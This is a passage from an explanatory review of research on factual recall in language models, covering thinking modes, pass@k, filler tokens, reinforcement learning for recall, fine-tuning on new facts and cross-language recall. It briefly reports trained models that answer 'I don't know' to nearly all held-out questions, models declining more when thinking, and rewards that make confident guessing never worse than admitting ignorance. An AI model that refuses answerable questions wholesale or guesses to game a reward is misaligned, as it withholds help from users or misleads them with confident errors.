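The passage might also let a model guess. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But larger models guess better, and the passage can make up for a fact that the model has only partly stored. A model needs about 10 bits of information to pick the right answer from 1,000 equally plausible ones, and only 3 bits if the passage narrows them to eight. An "encoded" fact is therefore one that the model can produce with help, and its weights may not contain the whole answer. One way to measure guessing would be to use passages about events after the model's training data ended.

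### Many attempts at the same question

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, using SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt is independent and has a probability p of being right, then:

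pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with a 2% chance of appearing in one attempt has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100. Large values of k, the number of attempts, therefore reveal answers that a model produces only rarely.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets models recall facts that they effectively cannot recall without it.

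However, guessing can also raise pass@100. A model that knows only that an event happened within a certain 50-year period, and guesses evenly among those years, also has a 2% chance of being right on each attempt and an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. Thinking could raise pass@100 just by making the guesses more varied, but that can't be the whole explanation, because thinking also raised single-attempt accuracy. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking made correct answers more consistent across repeated attempts in most of the models trained to think, whereas more varied guessing should make them less consistent.

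Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the benefit either. About a tenth of the SimpleQA Verified questions are labeled as needing reasoning or several steps, and thinking didn't clearly help more with these than with the rest. But there are so few of them that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

### Filler text and related facts

To find out why thinking helps with simple questions, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer as usual.

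| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single attempt | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Thinking replaced with filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Normal thinking, only samples that state facts and get them all right | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The last two rows leave out a few questions, so comparisons with the first two are approximate. Even so, meaningless filler seems to have produced about three-quarters of the single-attempt gain on SimpleQA Verified and an even larger share on EntityQuestions. A likely reason is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers.

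Another possible reason is that training made the model better at answering in thinking mode. To check this, the researchers replaced the thinking with a single "Let me think." The model did worse than it did with the phrase repeated, so the length itself helped. But on SimpleQA Verified, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

Real thinking beat filler more clearly over many attempts, so its content must help too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had stated while thinking, removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of a similar length. The facts could still mention the answer in another context, but removing every such mention reduced the benefit without eliminating it.

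For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, but listed all ten kings with thinking on. When the researchers turned thinking off and gave it the first nine names from that list, it answered correctly. When they gave it filler instead, it named the seventh king. The example shows how one remembered fact can lead to the next, though it isn't quite pure recall, since working through a list in order is a simple kind of reasoning.

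### When the intermediate facts are wrong

Thinking can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check the facts stated in 100 samples of thinking for each question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of the samples whose facts were all true and 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

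Hard questions may lead to both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, so these gaps don't show that one causes the other. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question. For each question, they plotted the success rate of samples with false facts against that of samples without them, then fitted a line. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. This suggests a real but smaller effect. However, they included questions with as few as ten samples in a group, and random variation in small samples can push the slope below 1 even if false facts have no effect.

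Keeping only samples whose stated facts were all correct raised accuracy by about 3 points on each test (last row of the table). Checking the facts required a web search, so this isn't a fair closed-book score, but the gain suggests that a model could recall more if it avoided inventing facts while thinking.

### Thirty pairs on more obscure questions

Li compared 30 models with and without thinking on his seven tiers of questions. Thinking improved the scores of 18 models, and the average gain was 2.3 points. On his regression line, making a model 1.4 times as large gives about the same gain.

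The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3, and much of this variation came from how often models declined to answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which often declined with thinking off, gained the most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the most, and Li attributes most of the losses to models declining more often when they think. The average is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking helps recall itself.

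The benefit of thinking was largest in tiers 3 and 4, and on average there was none in tier 7, the most obscure. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception. Its score in tier 7 rose from 8% to 15%, although some of its correct answers there may have been lucky guesses.

### Thinking off is not the same as no reasoning training

These experiments measure the effect of thinking in models that already have reasoning training. They don't measure the effect of the training, which changes the weights used in both modes. Comparing the two modes will understate the training's effect if it also improves direct answers, and overstate it if it makes them worse, perhaps because the model has learned to rely on thinking. The latter may have happened in the finished DeepSeek-V4 models, which scored below their base versions on SimpleQA Verified with thinking off.

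As a rough comparison, GPT-4.1, which had no dedicated training to think, recalled 66% of the WikiProfile facts directly, slightly more than GPT-5 with thinking off (62%). Including facts recalled only after the model wrote out its reasoning, the totals were 77% for GPT-4.1 and 84% for GPT-5. Thinking therefore added 22 points to GPT-5's score, but GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 by only 7. The two models may differ in size and pretraining, so that lead doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training either.

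When told to write out their reasoning, the Gemma 3 models, which also lacked dedicated training to think, became more likely to get a question right at least once but less likely to get it right consistently. Calderon and colleagues note that their models also differ in other ways, but suggest that reliable gains in recall may depend on training a model to think. This would fit Sprague and colleagues' finding that writing out the steps barely helped models without reasoning training on tasks other than mathematics and logic.

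### Whether storage or recall is the limit

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle, and that future gains may depend less on scale. Li argues that obscure facts take up space in the weights, so models will need more parameters to learn more of them. These conclusions rest on facts of very different obscurity, so they may not conflict.

WikiProfile uses facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, chosen because even small models were likely to have stored them. The hardest questions in Li's set ask, for example, which river the Bolshaya Khopa flows into, or about the work of computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. GPT-5 encoded 95% of the WikiProfile facts but answered only 44% of the questions in Li's tier 6. No model answered more than about 28% in tier 7.

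All three groups of researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes it possible to compare the benefit of thinking across their questions.

| Questions | Thinking off | Thinking on | Errors removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiProfile | 45.1% | 64.8% | 36% | Calderon and colleagues |
| Seven tiers of obscurity | 62.1% | 70.2% | 21% | Li |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 56.9% | 21% | Gekhman and colleagues |
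| SimpleQA Verified | 20.6% | 27.9% | 9% | Gekhman and colleagues |

The WikiProfile figure is somewhat too high because it counts facts that the model recalled in either mode, without subtracting any that it lost by thinking. Even so, thinking removed a substantial share of the errors on WikiProfile, but on SimpleQA Verified it removed only slightly more than the 6% that post-training removed for the DeepSeek-V4 models.

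The same pattern appears within Li's harder tiers. Thinking removed 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors in tier 5, 17% in tier 6 and 8% in tier 7. The decline isn't perfectly regular, since the figure for the easier tier 4 was 20%. The model had probably never stored most of the most obscure facts, because if it had stored them but couldn't retrieve them, thinking should have helped there at least as much as elsewhere. Some may also be stored too weakly for thinking to retrieve them. Running the encoding test on tiers 6 and 7 would help to distinguish these possibilities.

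Size also seems to improve recall. In Calderon and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3 models, the share of encoded facts recalled directly rose from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Accuracy could therefore keep rising with size even on a test where models had stored every fact. This fits the account by Smith and colleagues, in which facts interfere with one another less in larger models. Recall failures also rose with size, from 13% of all facts to about 32%, but the larger models had encoded far more facts that they could then fail to recall.

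Some recall failures may need to be fixed in pretraining rather than post-training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recall almost none of their stored facts when the pretraining text always worded each fact the same way. Many rare facts appear in only one or two documents, so models may store them in a form that is hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding model-generated questions and answers to the pretraining text.

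## Experiments that train recall with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can raise scores on factual questions if it rewards recalling facts instead of solving problems. In one experiment, it raised a small model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 30% to 46%, even though the researchers had removed every test question they found that covered the same fact as a training question. The gains seem to come from facts already in the weights. The gains almost disappear on SimpleQA, probably because small models have stored few of the answers.

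### One-hop questions without thinking

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used only one-hop questions, which can be answered with a single fact, and prompted the models for short answers with no working. Each model gave five answers to each training question. A larger language model compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then made the correct answers more likely and the others less likely.

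The researchers also made sure that the models weren't learning the test answers during training. For each test question, they searched for similar training questions and had a language model decide whether any asked for the same fact. They dropped test questions that had a match, which cut the Natural Questions test from 3,610 questions to 3,300.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
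|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27%, which matches the average of all 12 results in the table. Without SimpleQA, the average would be 36%. Llama's drop on SimpleQA amounts to 15 questions out of 2,192, so it could easily be chance.

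Larger models gained about as much. On Natural Questions, recall training raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 34.6% to 49.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model with this training almost matched the 72-billion-parameter model without it, so on this test the training helped about as much as a tenfold increase in size. Size still mattered after training, since the larger model's lead went from 13 points to 15.

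Some of the gain may come from clearer answers rather than better recall. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The judge never accepted an answer that the people rejected, which is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to get wrong answers past it. But it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers from before training and only 5 from after, so correct answers rose from 45 to 59 by the judge's count and from 56 to 64 by the human count. The samples are too small to give a reliable correction, but recall may have improved noticeably less than the table suggests.

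Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers left Llama at 29.5% on Natural Questions. It raised the PopQA score, also to 29.5%, a gain about three-quarters as large as the one from reinforcement learning. The filter for shared facts kept test questions that had the same answer as a training question but a different subject. A model could therefore improve by learning which answers are common, such as the most frequent occupations, and this may explain part of the PopQA gain under both methods.

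### Moving stored answers to the top

Reinforcement learning can't have taught the models the facts in the test, so it must have changed how they use what they had already stored. To see how, Yang and colleagues took the questions each model got wrong before this training and sampled 128 answers to each from that earlier version of the model. They then checked how many of these questions the trained model got right when it gave its most probable answer.

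The trained model got about 52% of the questions right when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in at least 65. The trained models got 6–13% right even when the correct answer had never appeared.

The pass@k results fit the same account. On Natural Questions, a trained model needed only one or two attempts to match what the untrained model achieved with 16 or 32. By 256 attempts, the gap had narrowed considerably. Training had apparently made correct answers that the model rarely gave into its most likely answers, without adding many new ones. As in the earlier pass@k experiments, though, some of the successes in 256 attempts must be lucky guesses.

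Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model helped very little. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, it will usually also be the most common of the 32.

It is less clear why practising on one set of facts should improve recall of others. Reinforcement learning may have repaired damage from earlier fine-tuning, as probably happened when DeepSeek-AI trained R1. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so comparing them with their pretrained base versions would help test this.

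### Why the hardest questions taught the most

Yang and colleagues also trained models on equal-sized parts of the training set, grouped by how often the model had answered each question correctly in 128 attempts before this training.

| Training questions | Correct answers in 128 attempts | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0 | 83% |
| Intermediate | 3–64 | 70% |
| Easiest | 65 or more | 31% |
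| Hardest and intermediate together | 0 or 3–64 | 100% |

The paper attributes 83% of the gain to the hardest questions, which made up only about 18% of the original training data. But training on the intermediate questions alone produced 70% of the gain, so the shares overlap. The experiment shows that hard questions are efficient training data, but not that the other questions contributed only 17% of the gain.

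A model can learn from questions it never answered correctly in 128 attempts, because its chance of answering them correctly may be small rather than zero. If it answers a question correctly once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of giving no correct answers in 128 attempts. Training samples 40 answers to each question, five on each of eight passes, so the chance that at least one is correct is 18%. Given hundreds of such questions, the model will answer many of them correctly at least once during training.

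The training algorithm also gives these rare successes extra weight. It scores each answer by comparing its reward r with the other rewards for the same question:

advantage = (r − mean of the five rewards) / standard deviation of the five rewards

If one of five answers is correct, its advantage is 2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5. If four are correct, each correct answer's advantage is only 0.5. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Questions the model already answers reliably are therefore of little use for training.

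### Recall training with written reasoning

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, which already had reasoning training, on TriviaQA questions and let it think before answering. An exact match with the reference answer earned 1 point, and a longer answer that contained the reference earned half a point.

They scored the results in two ways. Exact match requires the same wording as the reference, apart from details such as punctuation. Under the more lenient measure, another model extracts one answer from the response, and that answer counts as correct if it contains the reference.

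| Test | Exact match | Lenient measure |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27 points and the lenient measure rose by 10, which means that much of the exact-match gain came from learning to phrase answers in the format the test requires. On SimpleQA, the gain on the lenient measure wasn't statistically significant.

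After training, the model's reasoning on TriviaQA was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and didn't look consistently better. For example, when asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model listed Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" straight away. This fits the idea that training made correct answers more probable, and suggests that better reasoning wasn't the main cause of the improvement.

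Ma and Hewitt don't describe removing facts shared between the training and test questions, so their TriviaQA result separates recall from new learning less clearly than Yang and colleagues' experiment. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports a smaller average gain on TriviaQA, about 3 points on 1,000 held-out questions, and suggests that the models may have already seen much of the data.

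### Medical codes and other hierarchies

Some facts belong to a hierarchy, which a model can work through to recall them. In the ICD-9-CM system of medical codes, code 57.95 means "replacement of indwelling urinary catheter". A model that can't recall this procedure directly may first recall the chapter, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight pairs of released models on knowledge-recall tasks. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% when asked for only the answer, and the reasoning model R1 scored 77.8%. When the prompt told the models to work through the code hierarchy, V3 rose to 71.7% and R1 to 79.2%. This cut the gap from 23.7 points to 7.5, so V3 had evidently stored much of the knowledge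 it needed.

The original gap between R1 and V3 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because only R1 could think before answering. DeepSeek-V3.1, a single model that can run with thinking on or off, showed a similar gap of 27 points between its two modes. Thinking before answering may therefore account for most of R1's lead.

R1's advantage over V3 also depended on the length of the path to be recalled. Zhang and colleagues gave both models pairs of patent codes and asked for the nearest category containing both codes. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how accurately it recalled the path through the hierarchy. On the shortest paths, of two steps, V3 led by 0.865 to 0.725. R1 led on paths of four or more steps, with a lead of 0.107 at six steps. Each length had only 20 questions, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

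Their controlled experiment provides better evidence about reinforcement learning. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appeared close together in a large open collection of pretraining text. They trained on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared close together, and tested on 208 whose subject and answer did so more than 100 times. Qwen3-8B had failed every question in both sets three times. The two sets also covered different types of fact, so a model couldn't raise its test score just by learning common answers to one type of question.

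| Training method, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers, collected once | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers, collected again for every batch | 9.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers collected once | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers collected again for every pass | 7.7% |
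| Reinforcement learning on answers collected again for every update | 10.1% |

The best result was 21 correct answers out of 208. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 7.1%. A few of these successes might have come from asking again, since a model that fails three times may still succeed later. The 1% after ordinary fine-tuning suggests that this effect is small, although that fine-tuning may itself have made recall worse.

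Zhang and colleagues conclude that for the training to work, a model needs to practise on its own fresh answers, and that penalising wrong answers adds little. Yang and colleagues consider both important, because in their tests fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers raised Llama to only 36.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 46.4% for reinforcement learning. They might disagree because Yang and colleagues collected new answers only once per pass through the data, while Zhang and colleagues' best version did so for every batch.

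### How far this counts against the claim

These experiments are good evidence that recall scores can rise without more pretraining. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary reasoning training, which rewards answers in mathematics and code. GPT-OSS-20B had already received that training and still gained 10 points on TriviaQA from reinforcement learning on recall, so its earlier training must have left many stored facts hard to retrieve.

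The experiments also mostly involve small models and fairly easy tests. GPT-5.2 already scored 91% on TriviaQA in Ma and Hewitt's tests, which leaves little room for a similar gain. It scored 57% on Natural Questions, so it may have more room to improve there. The results for Qwen2.5-72B suggest that larger models can benefit from this training. Companies rarely publish details of their post-training, though, and some may already reward recall in their leading models.

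Higher accuracy may also come with more confident errors. Yang and colleagues' reward gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Other rewards can instead lead models to stop answering. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which also uses a language model as judge, reports that in 31 of 814 runs the trained model answered "I don't know" to at least 95% of held-out questions.

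### Why SimpleQA scores stayed flat

Yang and colleagues think training failed on SimpleQA because the models answered correctly too rarely to earn many rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, because models they trained on the easier tests, where rewards were plentiful, also made little or no progress on SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt found much the same after training on TriviaQA.

More likely, the small models had never stored most of the answers. Reinforcement learning can make a model more often give an answer it rarely gave before, but it can't reliably produce an answer that the weights don't contain. The result therefore fits the view that storage limits recall of obscure facts. It would be useful to repeat the experiment on a model that already answers half of SimpleQA correctly, since it may have stored many more of the answers without being able to produce them.

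### Fine-tuning on new facts

If the facts are missing, developers could try to add them through fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. The researchers classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

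The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test at its best point and 25.8% once it had learned all its training examples. On questions it had originally answered reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A simple regression described the results well:

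accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as practising known ones raised it.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" raised the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 43.0% to 61.8%. But it attempted only 58.7% of the test, so its accuracy over all questions fell to 36%.

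More recent work shows that most of this damage is avoidable. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell about 15 points from its peak. When they added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities too far from those of an earlier version, it learned almost as many new facts and the loss fell to about 2 points.

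To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points when the invented names, such as "Bergadena", resembled real ones, but by no more than 4 when they were random codes. The model seems to have confused new facts with similar old ones rather than run out of space. However, storing the countries of a million places takes only about 8 million bits, far below the roughly 3 billion that the 2-bit estimate would allow, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is nearly full.

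With enough suitable text, even a small model can learn many of the facts that SimpleQA tests. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models generate their own study material from source documents, then trained them on it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on material generated from the relevant Wikipedia pages scored 66% on a subset of SimpleQA, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model of that size clearly has room for these facts, so Llama's 5% probably reflects its pretraining rather than a fixed limit on its capacity. But Lin and colleagues chose documents that contained the answers. To cover Wikipedia more broadly, they trained another 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion generated tokens, which is closer to additional pretraining than to ordinary fine-tuning.

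## Knowledge recall across languages with unequal training data

Comparing a model's recall across languages is a way to study the effect of training data without changing the model. A model uses the same weights to answer in English and in Swahili, but its training text may contain thousands of times as much English. Leading models now understand exam questions in many languages, but they still miss many facts recorded mainly in local sources, and they often can't recall in one language what they learned in another. There is little evidence so far that reasoning training closes these gaps.

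### How much text each language has

*Babel* (2025) lists the shares of several languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The last column is calculated from these shares.

| Language | Speakers | Share of Common Crawl | Amount of English relative to this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 43.4% | 1 |
| Russian | 260 million | 6.2% | 7 times |
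| Hindi | 700 million | 0.2% | about 220 times |
| Bengali | 300 million | 0.1% | about 430 times |
| Urdu | 230 million | 0.02% | about 2,200 times |
| Swahili | 100 million | 0.008% | about 5,400 times |

Each language's share also depends on how researchers filter the web. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 30 trillion tokens that is 55% English, and puts the English share of FineWeb, a similar collection, at 78%. The HPLT collection has 16 trillion tokens of English and 3.2 billion of Basque, a ratio of 5,000 to 1. Developers of leading models rarely publish their language mix, so outsiders can compare scores only with rough estimates of how much text in each language a model was trained on.

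Text in small languages also covers fewer subjects. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn a language's grammar from Bible translations, but not recent facts such as election results. Some of the text is also labeled with the wrong language. When fluent speakers checked samples for Oepen and colleagues, they found that about 70% of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian.

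Developers can repeat scarce text during training, but this adds no new facts. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that gives existing models more pretraining in African languages, found 258 million tokens of Yoruba in three collections and repeated them to make about a billion.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

The German actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German versions of his films. Suppose a model can't name him when someone asks in Japanese who dubs Pitt in German. There are three possible reasons:

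- **Missing fact:** the model never stored the name, because it appears mostly in German text and too rarely even there.
- **Failed transfer:** the model learned the name from German text but can't recall it in Japanese.
- **Poor understanding:** the model doesn't understand the Japanese question.

Asking the same question in different ways can separate these causes:

| Cause | Asked in German | Asked in Japanese | Asked in Japanese, with the German article supplied |
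|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Failed transfer | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Poor understanding | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Real results are harder to interpret because models sometimes guess correctly, and a model that answers wrongly in German may have stored the fact but failed to recall it.

### Translated exams

Translated exams make languages easier to compare because they test the same facts in each one. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) covers MMLU in 42 languages, and *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang et al., 2025) covers MMLU-Pro in 29. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on the English MMLU and averaged 81.5% on OpenAI's translation into 14 languages. The gap is approximate because the scores come from different test runs, and translation errors may account for some of it.

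Most of the facts in these exams are well documented in English, so the scores depend mainly on understanding and transfer and are a poor measure of local knowledge.

For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 locally relevant questions in each of 31 languages, and had people translate the non-English questions into English and the English ones into the other languages. For the best of the 11 models they tested, switching from local questions to questions translated from English could change a score by more than 20 points. It also changed which languages appeared difficult. Questions translated from English can therefore give a seriously wrong estimate of how much a model knows about the places where people speak a language.

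### Facts found in only one Wikipedia

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer more directly. It has 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister. Each question was translated into the other 11 languages, and human annotators checked the questions and translations.

The overall score is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the article's language and the language being tested. The transfer score is the same share, calculated only over facts that the model gets right in the article's language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score therefore gives the model's accuracy in the article's language.

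For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the overall score was 34.5% and the transfer score 62.3%, so its accuracy in the article's language was about 55%. It missed about 45% of the facts even in that language, and failed to transfer another 21%. Goldman and colleagues then gave it increasing amounts of help:

| Help given to Gemini 2.0 Flash | Overall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 62.3% |
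| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| Name of the article's language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| Title of the article as well | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| Text from the article, in its original language | 94.3% | 96.0% |

When given the text, the model answered nearly every question correctly, so poor understanding probably caused few of its errors. Naming the right language also helped it recall some of the facts, so it had stored at least those. This resembles the results with invented biographies, where models stored facts that always appeared in the same wording but could not recall them when asked. A fact that appears only in German text may be similarly hard to recall when the question is in Japanese.

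Transfer was much better between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred all the facts it recalled in German to Indonesian, but only 23.5% of those it recalled in Portuguese to Japanese. These figures are imprecise because they come from at most 16 German and 28 Portuguese questions, but the pattern also appeared in other language pairs. One possible reason is that many answers are names, which a model can copy letter for letter only if the script is the same.

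Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. The score for transferring facts between languages rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a model about five times as large scored only about 7 points higher. The overall score kept rising, mainly because larger models knew more facts and so answered more questions correctly in the article's language.

The true rate of transfer may be lower than these scores suggest, because a fact with no Japanese Wikipedia article may still appear in other Japanese text, where a model could have learned it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may transfer facts better.

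### Local exams in 91 languages

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 four-option questions from school, university, professional and licensing exams. The questions are in 91 languages, up from 44 in the earlier *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024). GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted the questions into four types:

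- Universal: the answer is the same everywhere, as in physics or mathematics.
- Local rule: the answer varies by place, as with speed limits.
- Well-documented local fact: English reference works usually include the answer, as with major historical events.
- Little-documented local fact: the answer appears mainly in local sources, as with many traditional instruments and customs.

Each cell gives the score in the original language, then the score in English.

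| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 81.1% / 75.5% | 78.7% / 76.0% | 37.5% / 53.8% |
| Local rule | 77.7% / 69.7% | 76.2% / 71.6% | 36.9% / 43.6% |
| Well-documented local fact | 86.4% / 81.7% | 86.1% / 82.5% | 38.4% / 57.6% |
| Little-documented local fact | 75.2% / 63.3% | 72.5% / 63.4% | 29.5% / 35.4% |

Poor understanding is a serious problem for Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 16 points lower on universal questions when they are not in English, although the facts it needs are the same. Larger open models score higher on universal questions on average. In a regression on these questions, an average-sized open model scores about 54% in English and 45% in the original language. The estimated gap narrows slightly with model size, but the uncertainty is large enough that it may not narrow.

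The two leading models show the opposite pattern and score higher in the original language, even on universal questions. They are unlikely to be better at physics in Nepali than in English, so translation probably damaged some of the questions. GPT-5.5 produced the translations, and nobody checked all of them. About one in eight questions is about language and linguistics, and a question about Igbo grammar, for example, may make no sense in English.

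The universal questions give a rough measure of this damage. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 5.6 points higher in the original language on universal questions and 11.9 points higher on little-documented local facts, a difference of about 6 points. GPT-5.5 also shows a difference of about 6 points. On well-documented local facts, each model's advantage in the original language is within a point of its advantage on universal questions. This suggests that models recall little-documented facts better in the local language, as in ECLeKTic. But local terms are also harder to translate, so the real benefit may be less than 6 points.

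Even in the original language, the four leading models that Romanou and colleagues tested scored an average of 14.5 points lower on little-documented facts than on well-documented ones. One would expect this gap if recall depends on how often a fact appears in training text, but the evidence is only correlational. GPT-5.5 sorted the facts by how well documented they were, and it may have exaggerated the gap by treating facts it couldn't recall as obscure. It agreed with human annotators on about 80% of a sample of 100 questions.

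Some facts seem to be missing from nearly all models. On 13.6% of the questions about local facts, the tested models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. The share was 34% for questions about Ghana and 30% for questions about Nigeria. But on about half of those Ghanaian and Nigerian questions, the models did significantly worse than guessing. If they only lacked the knowledge, they would score near 25%, so a wrong answer key or a tempting wrong option may explain many of these failures.

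### Why scores can't be compared directly between languages

The questions in INCLUDE-2.0 come from different exams in each language, and Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing languages by their scores. This limits what can be learned from plotting each language's score against its share of training text, which would otherwise be useful. Three of Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores illustrate the problem. The document counts are for version 2.0 of the HPLT collection and come from Oepen and colleagues for Galician and from *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) for the other two languages.

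| Language | Web documents | Score in the original language |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 139 million | 90.3% |
| Nepali | 2.8 million | 90.5% |
| Galician | 3.0 million | 31.7% |

Scores in Dutch and Nepali are almost the same, although Dutch has 50 times as many documents. Galician has slightly more documents than Nepali and closely resembles Portuguese, yet no tested model scored above 31.7% in it. The low scores probably reflect faulty or unusually hard questions rather than an inability to read Galician.

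Gemini also scored 46% in Ga and 45% in Ewe, two languages of Ghana, and 23% in Oromo, spoken in Ethiopia. Low scores in languages with little text may reflect a lack of training data, but they could also result from harder exams or more errors in the questions.

A language's overall share of text can also hide differences between countries. Asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than average with local questions from Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average with those from Panama and Uruguay.

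### How languages compete for capacity

Training experiments give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers choose the mix of languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 such experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, but it measures loss on ordinary text, not answers to factual questions.

Text in one language can partly substitute for text in another. To predict the loss in a target language, Longpre and colleagues calculated an effective number of tokens:

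D_eff = D_t + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τ_other D_other

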